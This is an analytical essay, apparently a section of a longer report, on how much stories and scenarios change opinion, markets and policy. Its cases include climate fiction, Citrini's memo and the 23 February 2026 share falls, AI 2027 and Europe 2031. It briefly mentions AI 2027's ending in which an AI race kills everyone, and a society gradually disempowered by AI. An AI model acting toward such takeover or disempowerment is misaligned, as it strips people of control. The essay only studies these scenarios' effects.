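*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) depicts climate change as a sudden disaster in which a new ice age arrives in days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans a few weeks after its release and found that those who had seen it were more worried about climate change, and more willing to do something about it, than those who had not. However, people who were already worried may have been more likely to see the film. Only about one adult in ten had seen it, so it hardly affected national opinion.

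In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues avoided the second problem by questioning cinema-goers before and after the film. People came out more worried about climate change but thought it less likely to cause extreme events. Perhaps the instant ice age was so hard to believe that it made real warnings seem exaggerated. A frightening AI story could have the same effect, and researchers who measured only worry would count the story as a success.

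### From worry to action

Worry is easier to change than behaviour. In *(Un-)scientifically Spun*, Banerjee and Momsen (2025) gave 2,346 Americans short texts that presented carbon dioxide emissions as harmful, as beneficial or as having uncertain effects. The texts changed how harmful people thought emissions were. Participants could then do a dull task, searching pages of numbers, that earned a €3 donation to a carbon-offsetting charity for each correct page. Those who had become more worried didn't do significantly more of it.

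When readers of climate fiction do act, the action may be trivial. A teacher in Texas told Schneider-Mayerson that Barbara Kingsolver's novel *Flight Behavior* had made her reconsider her values and priorities, but the change she made was to her shopping bags.

In a Dutch experiment on nuclear power, people paid more after reading a story. The researchers wrote two stories of about 300 words, each set in a bleak future. In one, climate change has devastated the environment. In the other, the Netherlands depends on foreign energy. Participants received one or two euros and decided how much to put into a common pot. The pot stood for taxes to build a nuclear plant that would make everyone's electricity cheaper.

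People who had read a story gave 77 per cent of their money on average, compared with 65 per cent in a group that had read nothing and 67 per cent in a similar group recruited later. Readers therefore gave 15 to 18 per cent more than the others. Because the other groups had read nothing, the stories' arguments might have worked just as well in a plain paragraph. The researchers also tested the groups at different times instead of assigning people to them at random. Forty-five of the readers had already played the game without a story, and they gave no more after reading one, perhaps because they remembered their first answer.

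The Dutch stories ended by implying that the country should have built nuclear plants, and readers could then help to pay for one, so the payment followed directly from the story. The texts about emissions had no such connection with the task of searching for numbers. This may also explain why Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.21 SD on behaviour, since many of the dramas encouraged a specific action, such as getting vaccinated. Most stories of gradual disempowerment end with a problem that none of the characters knows how to fix, so a reader who wants to help has no clear action to take and may settle for a token one.

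### Persuasive, true or not

None of these experiments found that a story has to be accurate to persuade. In Banerjee and Momsen's study, texts presenting emissions as beneficial reduced people's concern more than texts about harm raised it. ChatGPT wrote each text in a scientific and an unscientific style, with the same facts in the same order, and the unscientific versions changed beliefs more. They mostly pushed people further in the direction they already leaned, so such texts could also make the public more divided.

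A story can mislead even when every word of it is true. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of clues about which of two possibilities was true. Some clues were equally likely either way, so they should not have changed anyone's estimate. In an invented example, a detective who is 80 per cent sure that the butler did it learns that it rained that night. Rain was equally likely whoever was guilty, so she should still be 80 per cent sure. Participants often reacted to such clues as if the two possibilities had become equally likely. They did this most when the clues were part of a story, less in an abstract problem about urns, and almost never when they were told outright in the same story that they had learned nothing.

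If readers of scenarios do the same, true but irrelevant details could push a low estimate up towards 50 per cent. Someone who gives gradual disempowerment a 5 per cent chance might raise it after reading an accurate description of an empty bank branch, although branches were closing long before AI could do a clerk's job. The same details would lower an estimate of 90 per cent. This goes beyond what the experiment tested, because readers of scenarios aren't choosing between two possibilities with known odds.

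A story can also persuade people of something its author didn't intend. Bacigalupi's novel *The Water Knife*, about refugees in a parched American Southwest, made many readers more sympathetic to people displaced by climate change. But a cashier in Pennsylvania who called himself very liberal told Schneider-Mayerson that he was frightened of what such people would do to him for his water. A reader of Europe 2031 could similarly conclude only that foreigners are dangerous.

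### What to expect from a story about slow AI harm

A reasonable guess from this evidence is that a good story of gradual disempowerment would raise its readers' concern by 0.1 to 0.3 SD at first. A plain account of the same events might raise it almost as much, and much of the effect would probably disappear within a month or two. The guess could be too low, because people have had less time to make up their minds about AI than about climate change or nuclear weapons. It could also be too high, because nearly all the dramas in the meta-analyses are about things people can easily picture, such as an illness or a neighbour who suffers prejudice.

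Slow AI harm differs most from the better-studied risks in how often later events remind people of a story about it. A reader of "The Tamarisk Hunter" will live through other droughts, and each may bring the story back to mind. *The Day After* appeared when nuclear missiles were already in the news. Someone who has read about a society that gradually stops needing its citizens will go back to a life in which the chatbot is helpful and the tax refund arrives early, and nothing in it will remind her of the story.

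## Have scenarios moved governments and markets?

A scenario that barely affects the average reader could still matter a great deal if a few of its readers run governments or large investment funds. Some AI scenarios have had such readers, but those readers may not have acted on them. A minister might read *AI 2027* and forget it, or quote it in support of a law she already wanted. To show that it changed her decision, we would have to know what she had planned before she read it, and rule out other things she learned around the same time as the cause.

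### Citrini's Monday

Citrini Research published its memo on Sunday 22 February 2026, and American shares fell the next day. The S&P 500 lost 1.0 per cent, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). Shares in many of the companies named in the memo fell much further, as Bloomberg's Vlastelica and Ford reported in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade as IBM drops most in*.

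| Share or index | Fall on 23 February | News that bears on it most directly |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13% | An announcement by Anthropic |
| DoorDash, American Express | At least 6% | The memo, in which AI agents bypass delivery apps and card fees |
| KKR, Blackstone | At least 6% | The memo, in which loans to software companies go bad |
| Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One, Apollo | At least 4% | The memo |
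| Dow Jones | 1.7% | Everything at once |
| Nasdaq | 1.1% | Everything at once |
| S&P 500 | 1.0% | Everything at once |

There was plenty of other news. On Friday the Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's main tariffs. He announced a temporary 10 per cent tariff the same day and raised it to 15 per cent on Saturday, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). On Monday Anthropic said its programming tool could help modernise software written in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, warned of bankruptcies among software companies.

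Reporters disagreed about which of these mattered most. TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* called Citrini's memo the main reason for the selling. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, put tariffs first and didn't treat the fear of AI as new. Reuters' *Wall Street ends sharply lower amid AI displacement fears* blamed both.

The fall in the index on 23 February is weak evidence that the memo moved the market. On 12 February, ten days before Citrini published, the S&P 500 had fallen further, by 1.6 per cent, as investors sold shares in companies likely to lose from AI (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*).

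Individual shares are more informative. Retailers held up well on Monday, according to TheStreet Pro, although they sell a lot of imported goods and a higher tariff should have hurt them. Delivery and payment companies, which import very little, fell hard. This suggests that fear of AI hurt those shares more than tariffs did. Anthropic's announcement about COBOL could explain IBM's fall, but it has no obvious connection with DoorDash, which the memo had used as a leading example of a business that AI would ruin. DoorDash's fall is therefore the best evidence that the memo moved prices.

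Michael O'Rourke, a market strategist, told Bloomberg that he had seen the market stay steady through real bad news, and "Now a literal work of fiction sends it into a tailspin." Krugman, who compared the memo to Welles's Martian broadcast, was also struck that it contained no new facts. He thinks the audience's mood explains the reactions to both the memo and the broadcast. Americans in 1938 were worried about a relapse into depression and the approach of war, and investors in February 2026 were worried about tariffs and a possible attack on Iran.

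A memo without new facts can still give investors a reason to sell if it connects facts they hadn't connected before. Even a trader who thinks the memo is nonsense will want to sell DoorDash first if they expect others to sell because of it. A fall in the price therefore doesn't show how many investors found the story convincing.

CHRO Association's *The Blog Post That Rattled Wall Street* reports that Rupak Ghose, a finance commentator, responded to the market reaction by asking whether a "Citrini effect", in which one newsletter drives down a whole sector's share prices, is now a bigger risk to market stability than AI. That seems exaggerated, since the index fell less on the day of the reaction than it had on 12 February.

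### What an event study can show

Economists use event studies to separate the effect of news about a company from general market movements. They use roughly the previous 100 trading days to estimate how a share usually moves with the market. Suppose DoorDash usually moves by 1.5 per cent for every 1 per cent move in the S&P 500. If the index falls by 1 per cent and DoorDash falls by 6 per cent, the market explains 1.5 percentage points of the fall, and the remaining 4.5 are the abnormal return. If the share's unexplained daily movements normally have a standard deviation of 2 per cent, that is too large to be ordinary noise. This shows that something unusual happened to DoorDash that day, but it doesn't identify the cause.

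*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), the only event study we know of that covers these days, treats Anthropic's COBOL announcement as the cause and leaves Citrini's memo out of its calendar of events. It follows eight companies that maintain or replace old software, including IBM, and 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that use it. Between 23 and 25 February, the first group fell by an average of 6.4 per cent relative to a benchmark of seven other technology companies, and the second by 2.6 per cent. Nearly all of this decline happened on the 23rd.

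Anthropic's COBOL news is a poor explanation for the second group's fall. By the study's own reasoning, the news might help such companies by making their old systems cheaper to replace. The group includes American Express and Capital One, both of which Citrini had named, so the memo may account for part of the fall. Tariffs may also have contributed.

The benchmark is also a problem because it includes Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow, which all appear in Citrini's memo, and software shares were among the day's worst performers. If the same news pulled the benchmark down, comparing other shares with it understates the news's effect on them. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns of this kind of distortion, because news about AI can affect companies in several industries at once. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) write in *Causal Inference in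 Financial Event Studies* that the method is especially unreliable in volatile periods and when the timing of an event depends on market conditions. Both conditions apply here, since a gloomy memo is more likely to go viral when investors are already nervous.

A better study would use minute-by-minute prices. The memo was out before trading opened on Monday, so if Anthropic's post appeared later in the day, the earliest falls couldn't have been a response to it. Researchers could also compare DoorDash with a similar company that Citrini didn't mention.

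Evidence from another field makes an overreaction plausible. *Mispricing Narratives after Social Unrest* reports on the share prices of companies that supply the police, after protests that had made "defund the police" a slogan. Laypeople and finance professionals predicted the prices less accurately when they read about the context of the protests, and more accurately when they read details of what the companies sold. Mutual funds in areas with protests were also 20 per cent less likely than other funds to hold the shares afterwards. By the same logic, a trader alarmed by Citrini's memo would have predicted DoorDash's share price better by reading the company's accounts than by reading another scenario.

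### Two readers in the White House

Pearl (2026), in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, notes that J. D. Vance, the American vice president, says he has read *AI 2027*. Vance said so in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times, in which he also doubted that the United States could pause AI development, because China might carry on. In the story's ending where everyone dies, OpenBrain continues for more or less the same reason. Vance may still have taken the danger more seriously after reading the story, but we know of no decision that he or anyone else in the administration has traced to it.

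The clearest effect of *AI 2027* has been on other scenario writers. *Europe 2031* calls it a major inspiration and thanks Kokotajlo and his colleagues.

Reagan is the best-known example of a leader whom a story is supposed to have changed. He watched *The Day After* before its broadcast in 1983, and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed and that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, writes that Reagan claimed in his diary that the film helped to change his views on nuclear war. The entry is more ambiguous than that, because a supporter of more missiles could have written the same thing. Reagan signed an arms treaty with the Soviet Union four years later, but by then the Soviet Union had a new leader who wanted one.

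### *Europe 2031* in Brussels

*Europe 2031* came out in June 2026. Pearl, relying on a Guardian report, says members of the European Parliament had read it and that it had informed unofficial talks between Britain and Germany. He doesn't name the members or say what came of the talks, so his account is evidence that the story reached people with power, but not that it changed what they did.

Better evidence comes from a critic, who has little reason to exaggerate the story's success. In *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, Frederike describes many closed-door meetings after the story's release. Within weeks, people had stopped asking how Europe could achieve sovereignty and started saying that it needed access to the leading American models, whatever it took. But after nearly every meeting, somebody quietly asked for help understanding the subject better, so the agreement may not have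 been very deep.

Real events were also moving opinion in the same direction. Two days after the story's release, the American government demanded that Anthropic block its newest model for everyone outside the United States and for all foreign citizens, according to The Parliament Magazine. An official who began to worry about access that month may have been responding to the order rather than the story. Daan Juijn, one of the story's writers, told the magazine that it had tapped into an existing frustration with Brussels: "For many people, we said the quiet part out loud." If he is right, the story was popular partly because opinion had already begun to change.

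### What worries the critics

Frederike's main complaint is that *Europe 2031* vividly describes what happens if Europe ignores the danger, but not what happens if Europe acts and the danger turns out not to be real. *Europe 2031* recommends that Europe have 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power by 2031. By its own assumptions, that means about 55 gigawatts, compared with about 2 today. Running constantly, this capacity would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than all of Germany used in 2024. A scenario in which Europe built all this and then didn't need it could be just as gripping.

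Pearl objects to the whole genre. He published a book of hypothetical disasters and told readers not to base decisions on it, but they still told him he had scared them, and some asked him for advice. That is only one writer's experience, though it fits what happened to Citrini's disclaimer. He also claims that such writers choose an apocalyptic ending and work backwards, which is wrong about *AI 2027*, whose team wrote forwards and didn't aim for its first ending. Pearl does grant that these stories can clear away "mental fog" when people keep discussing a subject without thinking it through.

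Lawson draws on a thirty-year history of American officials and companies staging imaginary cyberattacks, with names such as Cyber ShockWave and American Blackout. In a scenario from a 1996 RAND study, Iran launched devastating attacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson writes that in the real war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been Iran's least effective response. He sees the same pattern in an October 2026 report that AI companies are rehearsing for "the day after" a catastrophe and hurrying to educate members of Congress. Journalists then treat the rehearsal as a sign of danger because they assume serious people wouldn't rehearse for nothing. Lawson doesn't object to contingency planning, but he thinks the companies also use these exercises as marketing.

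It is reasonable to suspect the motives of a company that warns its product could transform or endanger civilisation, because the warning also advertises how powerful the product is. Finn (2026) writes in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, "The singularity is near, but the ..." A Hungarian essay, Qubit's *Az AI-katasztrófáról kész történeteink vannak, de a pozitív jövőt nehezen tudjuk elképzelni*, points out that such warnings can attract investment, and that expensive regulation can protect large companies from smaller competitors.

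Stories of gradual disempowerment can also serve commercial interests. Citrini's memo is bleak, but it also tells company directors that AI will soon do the work of expensive staff, which is a selling point for AI. According to Krasnova, in *A 38% stock crash and a ghost GDP*, the memo's co-author Alap Shah is the chief investment officer of an investment firm, and the memo encourages investors to protect themselves against the risks it describes. *Europe 2031* calls for huge investment in AI, and its contributors include people who have invested in European AI companies, though they took part in a personal capacity. These connections don't show that anyone wrote in bad faith, but they are a reason for scenario writers to publish their financial interests along with their assumptions.

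Qubit also notes that playing down the danger can be profitable, because companies that want to avoid regulation benefit when the public is calm. Since somebody gains whether the danger is played up or played down, asking who gains from a scenario can't settle whether it is right.

The best defence of these scenarios is that officials can't prepare for something they can't picture. An EU official may have read a dozen reports on "strategic dependence" without ever asking what she would do if Washington suddenly halved Europe's supply of computing power. In one version of its introduction, *Europe 2031* says that it has to show where Europe is heading by default before it can explain how to change course. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe told The Parliament Magazine that the portrait of out-of-touch officials is unfair, because people at the Commission understand the technology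 well. But officials can understand a technology and still have no plan for losing access to it.

This defence justifies getting officials to imagine the problem, but it doesn't justify the writers' solution. Zach Meyers, of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, takes the same danger seriously but recommends nearly the opposite. He thinks public investment in partnership with American companies would give Europe a false sense of security, and he would rather Europe build on its existing strengths, such as chip-making equipment. Juijn replies that few European companies can build data centres on the necessary scale, and that Europe could at least cut the power to American ones on its soil.

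### Warnings that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a warning about society can affect whether the predicted event happens, because people may act on it. The prediction is self-fulfilling if their actions bring the event about, as when a rumour of a bank failure causes one, and self-defeating if their actions prevent it.

A prediction can move a market without causing the predicted events. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that in 1814 a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with false news that Napoleon was dead, and London share prices rose until the hoax was exposed. Similarly, DoorDash's share price could fall because of Citrini's memo even if AI agents took no orders away from it.

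The memo could still make its own scenario more or less likely. After it appeared, DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang wrote that the industry would need to adapt to AI agents. If many executives respond by buying AI sooner and hiring fewer people, they will help start the layoffs in the story. But if lenders read it and stop making risky loans to software companies, there will be fewer loans to default in 2027.

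*Europe 2031* could similarly help to cause the dependence it warns about. It proposes making Europe harder to blackmail, partly by building data centres with American companies. Frederike argues that this would deepen Europe's dependence on three American cloud providers.

Finn raises the possibility that stories about AI affect how language models behave, since the models learn from text that includes those stories. Anthropic has trained some models on stories in which AI assistants give good advice in difficult situations. This effect matters less for gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require a model to misbehave.

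Resignation may matter more, because people who can picture losing their influence but not keeping it may not try very hard to keep it. The researchers who wrote the Qubit essay interviewed 60 Hungarian university students, half of them before ChatGPT came out. The students described bad futures easily and in detail, including machine dictatorships and the loss of useful work. Their good futures were short and vague, and mostly resembled the present with better healthcare and less housework. They rarely imagined any change in who owns or controls things.

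Self-defeating predictions are hard to score for accuracy. Suppose a forecaster thinks a country's citizens have a 40 per cent chance of losing control of their government without certain safeguards, and a 10 per cent chance with them. She gives parliament a 20 per cent chance of passing the safeguards, so her overall estimate is 34 per cent (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 40). She then publishes a story about the risk, which alarms people and raises the chance of safeguards to 70 per cent. The chance of the bad outcome falls to 19 per cent (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40). If it never happens, critics will say she raised a false alarm, even though her warning nearly halved the risk.

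She could protect herself by publishing the 40 and the 10 separately. If parliament acts, people can then judge her only on the 10, because the 40 describes what would have happened if the country had done nothing, which nobody will be able to observe.

Anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can use the same reasoning as an excuse. People who warned of cyber-catastrophe for thirty years can say that their warnings improved the defences. We can sometimes test such claims by looking at places that did less to prepare. Before the year 2000, many countries spent heavily to stop computers from misreading the new date, and little went wrong. But little went wrong in Italy and South Korea either, which had done much less, so at least some of the spending was probably unnecessary. If 2027 passes without a catastrophe, *AI 2027* will likewise deserve no credit without evidence of who acted on it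 and what would have happened otherwise.

It would be even harder to credit a warning about gradual disempowerment, because success would be uneventful. In the invented tax office, success might mean that several hundred officers still hear appeals in 2036 and that the finance ministry questions the cost every year.
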